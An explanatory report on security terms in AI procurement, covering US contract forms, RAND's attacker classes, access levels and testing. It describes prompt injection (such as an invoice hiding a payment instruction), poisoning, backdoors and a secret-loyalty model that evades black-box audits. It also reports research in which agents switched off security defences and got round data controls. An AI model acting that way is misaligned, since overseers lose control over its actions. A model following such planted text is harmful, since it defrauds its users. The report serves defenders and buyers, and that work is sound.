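# Security requirements in AI procurement: adversary classes, access levels and contract terms

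## Who supplies AI for sensitive work, how it is bought and how it is attacked

Security requirements in AI procurement are the conditions a buyer sets so that an AI system keeps working, and does not leak secrets, when someone tries to subvert it. They appear in the call for bids, in the contract and in the tests the buyer runs before it pays. Most of the systems now at issue are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large bodies of text to write, summarise, answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. The United States has the fullest public record, partly because its government publishes its buying rules and partly because it spends so much. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the Pentagon's portfolio for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026 at $13.4 billion.

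How security-sensitive a setting is depends on the harm an attacker could do by getting in and the likelihood that someone will try, so the same chatbot can be harmless in one office and sensitive in another. Anthropic, an American AI company, says the US defence department uses its models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. A foreign intelligence service would like to read the answers, and could learn from the questions alone what the officers are worried about. A bank worries more about theft. If its assistant reads customers' emails and can start a payment, a criminal has an obvious reason to write to it. For a power operator, reliability may matter more than secrecy, since bad advice to the control room when demand is high could cause a blackout across a city.

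### The parties

Few buyers of AI for sensitive work build their own models. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, describes how commercial firms came to lead in AI by spending their own money on products for businesses and consumers. Meanwhile, the traditional defence industry shrank from 51 large aerospace and defence contractors in the 1990s to five. A ministry that wants a capable model therefore usually adapts a civilian product.

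Anthropic's Claude models reached the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War) through a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud company. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* dates the partnership to November 2024. Amazon supplied the infrastructure for the versions sold to national security customers, and Palantir built Claude into working software on classified networks. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year prototype agreement directly with the department, worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards in the same round, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

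Each party in such a chain can see and alter different things. The table shows the usual division, though a contract or technical design can change it.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves); users' queries if it runs the service itself or receives the logs | The weights, by issuing a new version |
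| Cloud host | Machines, storage and network traffic; with administrator rights, perhaps the data passing through memory | Hardware, the software beneath the model, and who may log in |
| Integrator | The model's standing instructions, the documents and tools connected to it, often the logs | All of these (a reseller that only handles the sale may touch none of them) |
| Buyer | Its own data, the model's answers, and whatever logs the contract grants | User accounts and permissions; sometimes whether to accept a new version |

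A 2026 court case showed how much the design matters. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. At a hearing, the government's lawyer argued that the company might manipulate future updates to interfere with operations. Anthropic replied that it could not alter Claude once the model was running on government systems. The lawyer did not dispute this, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, and the government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could push an update without the department's consent. This concession is stronger evidence than the company's own statement, although the government added that an audit was still under way. Customers who use a model through the developer's public website have no such protection against updates they haven't approved.

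The buyer may also have no contract with the party that matters most. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that developers, operators, integrators and service providers may not be parties to the main contract. If a ministry buys through an integrator, it has to ask the integrator to obtain anything it wants from the developer.

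### The stages

A purchase begins with a solicitation, in which the buyer publishes what it needs and invites offers. The buyer sees only what bidders choose to show, such as documents, test scores or a demonstration. It can still change the requirements easily, and competing bidders have a reason to agree to them. At award, the buyer picks a supplier and the terms become binding. If the terms don't include a right to see logs or refuse an update, the buyer will have to negotiate for it later.

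At acceptance, the buyer tests what it has received and agrees that it meets the contract. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April 2026 filing in which Anthropic stressed that the Pentagon could test models before deployment. Such testing usually covers the model's behaviour, and the buyer seldom has the weights or training data to examine.

The operation phase lasts longest and involves the most people. Users feed in fresh data, the integrator connects new tools, the host's engineers repair machines and the developer offers new versions. Closeout follows, when the parties settle accounts, the buyer recovers its data and the supplier gives up its access. This can be slow. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, the security professionals' association ASIS International reported that removing the company's products would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to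 reconfigure the data they fed into models, work out again how to share it with the intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as the military expected.

### The contract forms

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the common rulebook for purchases by US executive agencies, and each agency may add a supplement. Purchases under the FAR come with standard clauses, and only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to bind the government, may sign, administer or end the contract. The rewritten opening part of the FAR, in the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), gives these officers wide latitude and allows buying teams any sensible practice that no law or rule forbids. It also directs them to prefer commercial products to "Government-unique solutions" and states that trying to eliminate all risk costs too much. An officer can therefore ask for an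 unusual security term, but the rules generally steer officers towards buying what everyone else buys.

A schedule contract is a standing agreement that many agencies can use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, runs the main one. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* describes it as a long-term, governmentwide contract giving access to millions of commercial products and services. GSA settles the general terms with each supplier once, and agencies then place orders under those terms, adding requirements for their own work. A security term in the schedule contract, or a gap in its security terms, can therefore affect many purchases.

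A deviation is a departure from the regulation, such as the use of a clause that conflicts with it. An individual deviation affects one contract action, and a class deviation affects more than one. Agencies can use class deviations to apply new rules before formal rulemaking, which is slower and includes public comment, is complete. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out this sequence for GSA's own supplement. GSA's clause for purchases of large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001 (the "GSA clause"), was also issued as a class deviation and took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause remains in effect until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule.

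Much of the federal procurement system currently operates under class deviations from the FAR. The law firm Wiley reported in September 2026, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, that virtually all federal agencies had adopted model deviations covering the whole FAR, while the government had begun only eight of the twelve rulemakings needed to make the rewrite permanent. The pressure to finish the rulemakings may also have eased a little. Under the older text, *1.404 Class deviations*, an agency that needs a deviation permanently "should" propose a FAR revision where appropriate, but under the 2025 model text it "may".

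An Other Transaction agreement (OTA) is not governed by the FAR. The Pentagon uses OTAs mainly for prototypes, and Anthropic's $200 million award was an OTA. Officials and the supplier negotiate from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can move to production under another OTA or an ordinary FAR contract. Its spending commitments through OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition pathway.

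The freedom OTAs allow attracts firms that dislike government paperwork, but it also means that standard security clauses are not included automatically. If the negotiators forget to ask for incident reports, the agreement gives the government no right to them. GAO warned of weaker accountability and transparency. Of 18 weapon programmes it examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, and officials cited reducing risk as a reason. They were thinking mainly of costs, and the sample does not represent all OTAs, so this is only indirect evidence about security.

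Finally, there are the supplier's standard commercial terms, which a customer accepts by clicking a box or signing an order form. A bank or privately owned power company does not buy under the FAR, and its negotiation often starts from these terms. *Contract clauses*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, suggests that the buyer of an off-the-shelf product compare the vendor's licence with its own needs and look for gaps, whereas the buyer of a customised system can write its requirements into the contract. Federal buyers also have the GSA clause, which overrides conflicting commercial terms, as Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

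### What is different about buying AI

All these forms are older than language models, and they work best when the buyer can check a product on delivery and expect it not to change. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour remotely by installing new weights or editing the instructions and filters around them. New weights are harder to inspect than a remote update to ordinary software, because an engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that differ between two versions of a model as they would code. A model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Lugo and Davis describe how performance drifts as the missions and data around a system change.

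The same input can also give different outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a secret on each independent attempt. A tester who tries a hundred times has a $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$ chance of seeing no leak. An attacker with a script can try ten thousand times and expect about ten successes.

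It is also impossible to test every input. If a model recognises 50,000 word fragments, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or roughly $10^{94}$, possible messages of twenty fragments. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but a tester can read the code, find that it treats a whole range of values alike and check one value from the range. This works less well for machine learning because, as Bowne explains, the computer has built its model from examples and no programmer wrote the rules. A small change of wording may produce a quite different response. A buyer therefore has to decide which failures to look for and how thoroughly to test for them.

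Lugo and Davis followed two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning steps of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. They found that existing guidance consistently covered general cybersecurity but gave defence buyers much less help with controlling training data, tracing a model's origins or deciding when drift calls for retraining. They tested the documents, so their study cannot show how well an experienced programme office fills the gaps.

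### The main attacks

Some attacks need only a way to put text in front of the model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, to make it act against its user or operator. A thief might send a bank an invoice containing an instruction in white type, invisible to the clerk, for the bank's AI assistant to pay a different account.

Extraction means obtaining confidential data or model weights that a system's owner meant to keep inside it. An attacker may extract data by querying the model repeatedly, or copy the weights from a poorly secured server. An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and look for weaknesses without being observed.

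Other attacks can begin long before delivery. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false or slanted examples to a model's training data. If a power operator trains a forecasting model on sensor readings, someone who tampers with the sensors could make the model underestimate demand on hot afternoons.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a particular date, is present. A model with a backdoor can pass every acceptance test that doesn't include the trigger.

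A supply-chain compromise reaches the buyer through something its supplier obtained elsewhere, such as a pre-trained model, a dataset or a software tool. Lugo and Davis note that model weights can carry backdoors and the effects of poisoned data into a working system. An attack on one company can therefore compromise a ministry that has never dealt with it.

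## Adversary classes: who might attack the system

An adversary class is a group of possible attackers whom a buyer treats alike because they could do much the same things to a system. "Hackers" is too broad to be one, because a bidder can't tell from it whether to prepare for one teenager working for a weekend or a hundred professionals working for a year, or whether the attacker already has a password. A buyer can define its classes by attackers' resources (money, people, skill and time), position (whether they are outside the system, use it, work on it or supply part of it) or goals (such as theft, fraud or sabotage).

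An attacker's goals help a buyer work out what needs protecting. A ministry that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has no reason to fear theft of the weights, but it still has to worry about someone who wants to read its documents or corrupt its answers. The US standards agency NIST sorts attacks on machine learning partly by goal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that states, criminals, terrorists and politically motivated hackers can cause different outcomes with identical capabilities, because their aims and constraints differ. But a buyer can't set a level of protection from goals alone, because they say little about how hard an attacker is to stop. An intelligence service and a student may want the same file. The purpose of a theft can also change, as when a criminal steals a file for ransom and then sells it to a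 government.

### Classes by resources

The scale that Gekker and colleagues use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on what it would take to stop someone stealing the weights of the most advanced models. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. A later RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind the models, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged.

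| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure, but no access |
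| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
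| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

OC1 covers hobbyists and experienced hackers who try the same attack on many targets at once. OC2 usually covers professional hackers working alone, and capable gangs when the target isn't a priority. OC3 includes famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies operate at OC4. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most.

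The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation, so the same attacker can appear in several classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A ministry that expects interest from a foreign state therefore needs to estimate how much that state would spend on attacking it. A system holding routine correspondence might be one of a hundred OC4 targets that year, while a system used to plan military operations might be one of the few that justify an OC5 operation.

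RAND asked experts how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a buyer worried only about criminals could leave out the defences against those eight. However, the scores don't account for repeated attempts. If one amateur operation has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent operations succeeds is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. OC1 may therefore be a greater threat to a system that anyone on the internet can reach than a buyer would expect from its $1,000 budget.

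Some attacks need very few resources. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with open-source software and tricking staff. These methods work mainly because of defenders' mistakes. The experts considered compromising hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

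RAND considered only the theft of model weights when it developed the scale, leaving out data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't make the system run code. A power operator worried about sabotage can still use the definitions of the five classes, but not the experts' scores.

In a July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations used the scale to propose test specifications for attackers from OC3 to OC5. They report that companies can buy tests that imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, but that no commercial service can fully imitate OC5. They also propose a tamper-resistant device for holding weights that should withstand OC5. FIPS 140-3, an existing US standard for secure hardware, wasn't written with such attackers explicitly in mind, and leading firms estimate that developing adequate tamper resistance would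 take 18 months to four years.

The agenda also estimates that an AI developer could protect its weights against OC3 in about a year and against OC4 in two to three years, but that protection against OC5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. No bidder is therefore likely to meet a solicitation that requires protection against OC5 by next spring.

Irregular sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and the agenda discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the company's market. The agenda's admission that nobody sells a full OC5 test is more credible because Irregular would be an obvious seller. The agenda is weaker evidence that the field has accepted the scale. Sella Nevo is an author of the agenda and of both RAND reports, so the scale's users overlap with its creators.

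### Classes by position

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, University of Southampton, October 2026) groups attackers into three classes by their position relative to the system rather than by who they are. The method inspects records such as configuration files, build logs and vulnerability scans, and scores each security control from 0 to 3. It then calculates how feasible each of 54 attack techniques remains with those controls in place. The techniques come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

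A supply-chain adversary can influence the third-party software in a system, the process of building the system, or the distribution of the model. Defences include fixing the exact version of each component, checking digital signatures and scanning for known vulnerabilities.

An API-level attacker sends requests through the system's application programming interface (API), the same channel that customers' programs use. This attacker can't see inside the model or change the code or settings without a further break-in.

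An insider with data access can read, add or alter training or operational data within the limits of their permissions. Access controls, audit logs and a rule that sensitive tasks require at least two people make this access harder to misuse.

A deployment may be open to any or all of these attackers. Classifying them by position helps buyers because positions are much easier to establish than motives. The contract and the system design should show who can log in, who can edit the data and where the software comes from. The framework assumes that anyone in the relevant position may try an attack repeatedly. It does not estimate attackers' intent, how often they attack, what they would gain or how they would adapt to a new defence.

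These omissions make it harder to decide what to fix first. Huang and colleagues tested the framework on five open-source projects, including KServe, a program for running models on servers. KServe had 19 techniques at the highest feasibility score, both before and after the researchers recalculated with a set of controls raised to full strength. The list doesn't show which of these techniques anyone is likely to try. The number is probably too high for an organisation that runs KServe well, because the researchers counted a control as missing if they couldn't see it in the project's public files.

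### Why a buyer needs both

Suppose a ministry's AI assistant answers questions from confidential case files. A disgruntled records clerk with no money can copy the files in an afternoon, or quietly edit them so that the assistant gives wrong answers. Ten professional criminals spend four months and $1 million trying to get in, but obtain only the passwords of three employees who have no access to case files. The clerk does far more harm, even though, judged by money and manpower, the clerk barely reaches OC1 and the criminals are at OC3.

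RAND dealt with this problem by putting insiders in OC3 whatever their budget, because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a major criminal group, although the defences only partly overlap. This is sensible, but it means that OC3 is no longer defined purely by resources, and the exception is easy to miss. Gekker and colleagues at one point sum up OC3 as "persistent non-state actors", which is unlikely to make a supplier think of insiders. A buyer that asks for protection only up to OC2 leaves insiders out, although RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system with that level of protection.

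Two insiders with the same access can require different defenses. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies, according to Gekker and colleagues. Once hired, such an operative may have the same permissions as a contractor with a grudge, but the operative also has a government to supply false papers and technical help, and was an adversary before being hired. Audit logs and a second approval for sensitive changes might stop the contractor, but the employer also needs to vet new hires carefully to stop the operative.

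Attackers outside the organisation also differ in their resources. A limit of 100 questions a day may stop a student with one account, but an intelligence service can open a thousand accounts. A useful adversary class therefore specifies both the attacker's resources and their position, for example "an employee of the integrator, acting alone, who can edit the documents connected to the model". With that description, a bidder can design a defence and a tester can simulate the attack.

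### Hard cases

**A stranger whose email the system reads.** Neither scheme fully covers a stranger who emails the bank assistant that can start payments. RAND excluded most prompt injection, and Huang and colleagues' API-level attacker sends requests to the system directly. The stranger has no account and hasn't broken into anything, but if the assistant obeys instructions hidden in the email, the stranger can start payments through it.

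Gekker and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, models that carry out tasks using other software. Anyone who can influence an agent can use its abilities from inside the target. It makes sense to treat everyone whose text the model reads as a separate adversary class. If the model reads a public inbox, that class includes anyone with an email address, and it has to start at OC1 because sending an email costs almost nothing.

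**An authorised user who turns hostile** fits the existing schemes better, but the right class depends on the person's access. An employee who can only type questions into a chatbot resembles an API-level attacker, while one who can change the documents it draws on is an insider with data access. A buyer with a single class for "staff" will miss this difference.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count an employee who passes secrets to an outsider as acting without authorisation, even if the employee was authorised to see them. They also list former employees as a separate risk, because people keep their knowledge after they lose access. Including employees in an adversary class is not an accusation, because the class covers what they could do if they became angry, needed money or gave in to blackmail. A background check at hiring can't rule out any of these.

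**A supplier subject to a foreign government's orders.** Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country is trying to steal weights secretly. A government with power over the supplier may not need to break in, because it can order the company to hand over customers' queries or prepare a special version of the model, for a tiny fraction of the $10 million RAND allows for an OC4 operation. RAND accepts that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations operating there.

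A supplier under government orders has the access described in the supply-chain class, but some of the usual defences fail. A digital signature proves that an update came from the supplier, but not that the supplier was free to refuse. Even an honest company may have to obey an order its managers hate. Which governments count as foreign depends on where the buyer is. For a European ministry using an American model, they include the US government. Some procurement rules take into account who owns or controls the supplier. A buyer that still wants the product can at least assume an attacker with a state's resources and the supplier's access, and assess what the supplier could see or change under orders.

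**A model that misbehaves with no attacker behind it** is not an adversary on a strict definition. Huang and colleagues separate safety, which concerns unintended failures, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks, and their framework covers only security. AI agents make this distinction harder to apply. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents doing harmless tasks met an obstacle and then exploited vulnerabilities, switched off security defences or got around controls on data leaving the system. Nobody had told them to attack anything, and instructions to be creative and make sure the task got done could be enough to cause this behaviour.

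An AI agent that causes harm without anyone directing it may look exactly like an attacker to the buyer. It has an insider's permissions and can make thousands of attempts at once, though it can't plug in a USB stick or follow someone through a locked door. In their project on AI as an attacker, Gekker and colleagues assume that a person or another AI system is directing the agent, but they say most of the work would also help if nobody were. Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the damage in both cases.

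It makes sense, then, to include the misbehaving agent among the threats the system must withstand, but to call it a malfunction rather than an adversary. The name can affect how quickly the supplier responds. If an agent deletes a folder, investigators may need weeks to find out whether a hidden instruction or a bad plan was responsible. A contract that obliges the supplier to act only after an "attack" would give the supplier a reason to wait until they finish.

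### Can buyers estimate what attackers can do?

All this depends on knowledge the buyer may not have. RAND says that many advanced attackers stay hidden for years, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A buyer that counts reported incidents will therefore underestimate the most capable attackers. Costs can also mislead. A newly discovered flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns it can use it again for very little.

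The experts also disagree with one another. Those RAND interviewed differed much more about what OC4 and OC5 could do than about OC1 to OC3, so the estimates that the most sensitive buyers need are the least certain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a panel of only 20 people, and some of the panel's disagreements followed professional background. Former intelligence people mostly thought that defences such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some conventional cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money, and a procurement officer in a regional health authority is unlikely to be able to resolve that disagreement.

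The usual reply is that a buyer assumes something about attackers whether or not it writes the assumption down. A contract that asks for "appropriate security" lets the supplier choose which attacker to defend against, and the supplier has a reason to choose a weak one. If the contract specifies "OC3, including insiders at the integrator", bidders know what they are pricing, testers know whom to imitate, and an intelligence agency can tell the buyer if the assumed attacker is too weak. RAND makes a version of this argument for its own scale. It admits that combining funding, skill, staff and access into one scale is a simplification, but says that stating each class's capabilities lets readers adjust their requirements if they face different threats.

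The estimate also needn't be precise. Each class has a budget 10 or 100 times that of the class below, so a buyer doesn't have to know whether a criminal group would spend $200,000 or $600,000. But the buyer does need to choose the right class. If a developer needs about a year to protect its weights against OC3 and at least five to protect them against OC5, a buyer that chooses too high a class may end up with no bidders. A buyer that chooses too low a class may get a system that meets every requirement and still fails against the first serious attacker.

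The reply is convincing for OC1 to OC3, where experts broadly agree and a buyer can pay someone to imitate the attacker. It is weaker for OC4. For OC5, a buyer can write the assumption down, but no service on the market can fully test the system against it. A ministry that expects such an attacker needs help from its government's intelligence agencies, and should be wary of a supplier that claims to have already proved its system safe.

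Any assumption about attackers will also become outdated. Gekker and colleagues report that AI tools are speeding up the search for vulnerabilities and making it easier to deceive people on a large scale. RAND's definitions still work because they depend on whether an operation is comparable to the work of ten professionals over several months, which one person with good AI tools might now manage. The familiar examples are less reliable, and a buyer that dismisses hobbyists as OC1 because they were OC1 in 2024 may be underestimating what they can do now. The assumption therefore needs a date and someone responsible for reviewing it, especially in a contract that will run for several years.

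## Access levels and how to match them to adversaries

An access level is what a person can see or change in an AI system. Once a buyer has chosen its adversary classes, it has to work out which access level each class could reach. The table lists seven levels, roughly from the outermost to the innermost. A token is a word or word fragment, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

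| Access level | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting text the model reads | Prompt injection; false statements that end up in a summary | Anyone who can send a letter or edit a page or document that the model will open |
| Sending queries | Coaxing out confidential data; getting round refusals; trying many wordings | Users, and anyone with a user's password |
| Seeing token probabilities | Measuring how close the model is to revealing something; inferring details of its design | Customers of some commercial services |
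| Fine-tuning through an interface | Weakening refusals; planting a backdoor in the customised version | Customers who pay for the service, often the integrator |
| Reading weights | Running a private copy; studying it for weaknesses without limit | The developer and perhaps the host; everyone, if the model is open-weight |
| Altering weights | Changing any behaviour of the model, including planting a backdoor | The developer, and whoever controls the server or the download |
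| Altering training data | Shaping the model's behaviour before anyone uses it | The developer, its data suppliers, and owners of websites the developer collects |

An adversary can sometimes take control of an assistant just by planting text in what it reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST guide also known as AI 100-2, explains that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The model has no reliable way to tell a clerk's request from a sentence in the letter the clerk asked it to summarise. However, the person who planted the text may never see the result, whereas someone who can send queries sees each answer and can adjust the next attempt.

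Token probabilities let an attacker or tester detect memorized text with far fewer queries. Suppose a model has memorized a confidential six-token phrase and would choose each correct token with a probability of 0.2. The chance that it writes the whole phrase on one attempt is $0.2^6 = 0.000064$, or 1 in 15,625. Someone who sees only the text would need thousands of attempts to notice the danger, while someone who suspects what the phrase is and can see the probabilities needs about six queries, one for each token.

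The chance of extracting a phrase also depends on whether the user can control how the model samples tokens. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that if the correct token is the $r_t$-th most likely at position $t$, a user who can adjust the sampling settings has at most a $\prod_t 1/r_t$ chance of extracting the phrase on each attempt. If all six tokens in the example are the second most likely, the maximum is $1/2^6$, or 1 in 64. A real attacker would do worse, because the calculation assumes they already know the ranks. In the paper's comparison of commercial services, OpenAI's GPT-5 offered neither probabilities nor control over sampling, Anthropic's Claude offered only control over sampling, and Google's Gemini offered both, with probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens.

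Fine-tuning can accidentally make a model less safe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that entirely harmless training examples could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, although the effects of fine-tuning attacks varied greatly between models. An integrator that fine-tunes a model on a ministry's old letters may therefore undo some of the developer's safety work without noticing.

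To change the ministry's assistant, an attacker has to get altered weights onto the server that runs it or into the file that the ministry downloads. An attacker who can only read the weights can alter their own copy, but the assistant will still run the original.

Altering training data may not require a break-in. Developers collect text from a huge number of websites, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the web addresses listed in a dataset and replace their content. This attacker might have no account with the developer and never see the finished model.

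The levels are therefore only loosely ordered, since a person can hold a high one without those below it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by separate yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether they can see the model, insert text while it is in use, or insert data while it is being trained. A buyer can likewise record every level an adversary holds, instead of only the highest. The buyer should also record access to the model's standing instructions, connected documents, tools and logs. For example, an engineer who can read logged conversations can learn a ministry's secrets without access to the weights.

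### NIST's capabilities and the coloured boxes

NIST AI 100-2 lists four capabilities that an attacker on a generative model might have. "Resource control" means planting text in something the model will read. "Query access" covers sending queries and seeing token probabilities, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it varies with how much the service returns and how much control it gives. "Training data control" means control over data used to train the model. "Model control" covers fine-tuning through an interface as well as altering weights directly, so it applies to a student who retrains a private copy and to a spy who replaces the ministry's copy. A buyer needs to separate these two cases because only the spy changes what the ministry's staff see.

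The guide lists six capabilities for predictive models, such as a power operator's demand forecaster. They include control over the program's source code and over the data the model receives in use, such as sensor readings.

Neither list includes reading weights, which NIST treats as a kind of knowledge rather than a kind of access. It classifies an attacker's knowledge as black-box, grey-box or white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its outputs. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between.

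These terms are too vague for a contract. In Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, a grey-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and has similar data, but can't see inside the model. In Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a grey-box tester can see token probabilities and some of the model's internal calculations. If a ministry orders a "grey-box test", the supplier could reasonably offer either level of access. It is safer for the contract to list exactly what the tester can see and change.

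### Why testers need at least an attacker's access

An attacker's access is what an adversary has or could obtain, with or without permission. A tester's access is what the supplier grants to the people checking the system, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a ministry's testers get an ordinary user account for a week and find nothing. The ministry has learned something about what hostile users could do in a week, but very little about what an intelligence service could do if it stole the weights and studied them for a year.

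*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that the worst behaviour testers find by sending queries is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, because nobody can try every input and some attackers can change more than the input. The researchers therefore also attacked models by altering their weights or internal calculations. The success of some of these attacks correlated with the success of input-only attacks held back for comparison, so deeper access can also help testers judge the risk from attackers who don't have it.

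Testers may need more access than the attacker because they have less time. In the example of the confidential phrase, a patient criminal can keep sending queries until the model outputs it. A tester who has two weeks and other things to check may need the probabilities to find the same weakness.

Developers have good reasons to resist giving testers more access. A competitor who obtained the weights would avoid most of the cost of developing the model. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. They add that a tester who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Buyers also have reason to worry about leaks, because an attacker could steal a tester's findings and use them to get past the safeguards.

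Developers can give testers deep access without handing over the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a tester opens, non-disclosure agreements and testing on the developer's premises.

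These measures protect fairly well against theft of the weights, but less well against leaks of what testers learn, because a tester can remember a successful attack after losing their account. Any buyer that commissions deep testing should add the testers to its own list of possible insiders. It should also expect some difficulty in getting the access it requests. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model, and that the tools for protecting secrets during such tests needed to become more efficient.

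The argument for using the attacker's access as the minimum still holds, because the buyer faces the same attacker even if a supplier refuses that access. In that case, the buyer can ask the developer's own staff to run the test while an independent tester watches, or keep its most sensitive data out of the system.

### Experiments in which access changed the result

The clearest example is a model with a secret loyalty, which covertly works for someone's interests while seeming normal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician. The models were meant to do this only if a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and they did it in about 70 per cent of conversations with such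 users.

The researchers then audited the models using five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prompts that started the model's answer for it. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about detected the loyalty in 0 per cent of attempts, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, but many combinations of model and technique still had no successes.

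Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture and had another AI model rate how worrying each conversation was. In the sample from the mixture with 12.5 per cent poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of three was. About 12 of the 100 conversations in the first sample would have been poisoned, so the model probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, but an investigator needs to find only one.

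The numbers are small, and the researchers warn that a cleverer attacker could write poisoned examples that look harmless. The result is still useful to buyers because the poison was in the fine-tuning data. An integrator often prepares this data itself and can show it to a tester much more easily than a developer can show the trillions of words used to train the original model.

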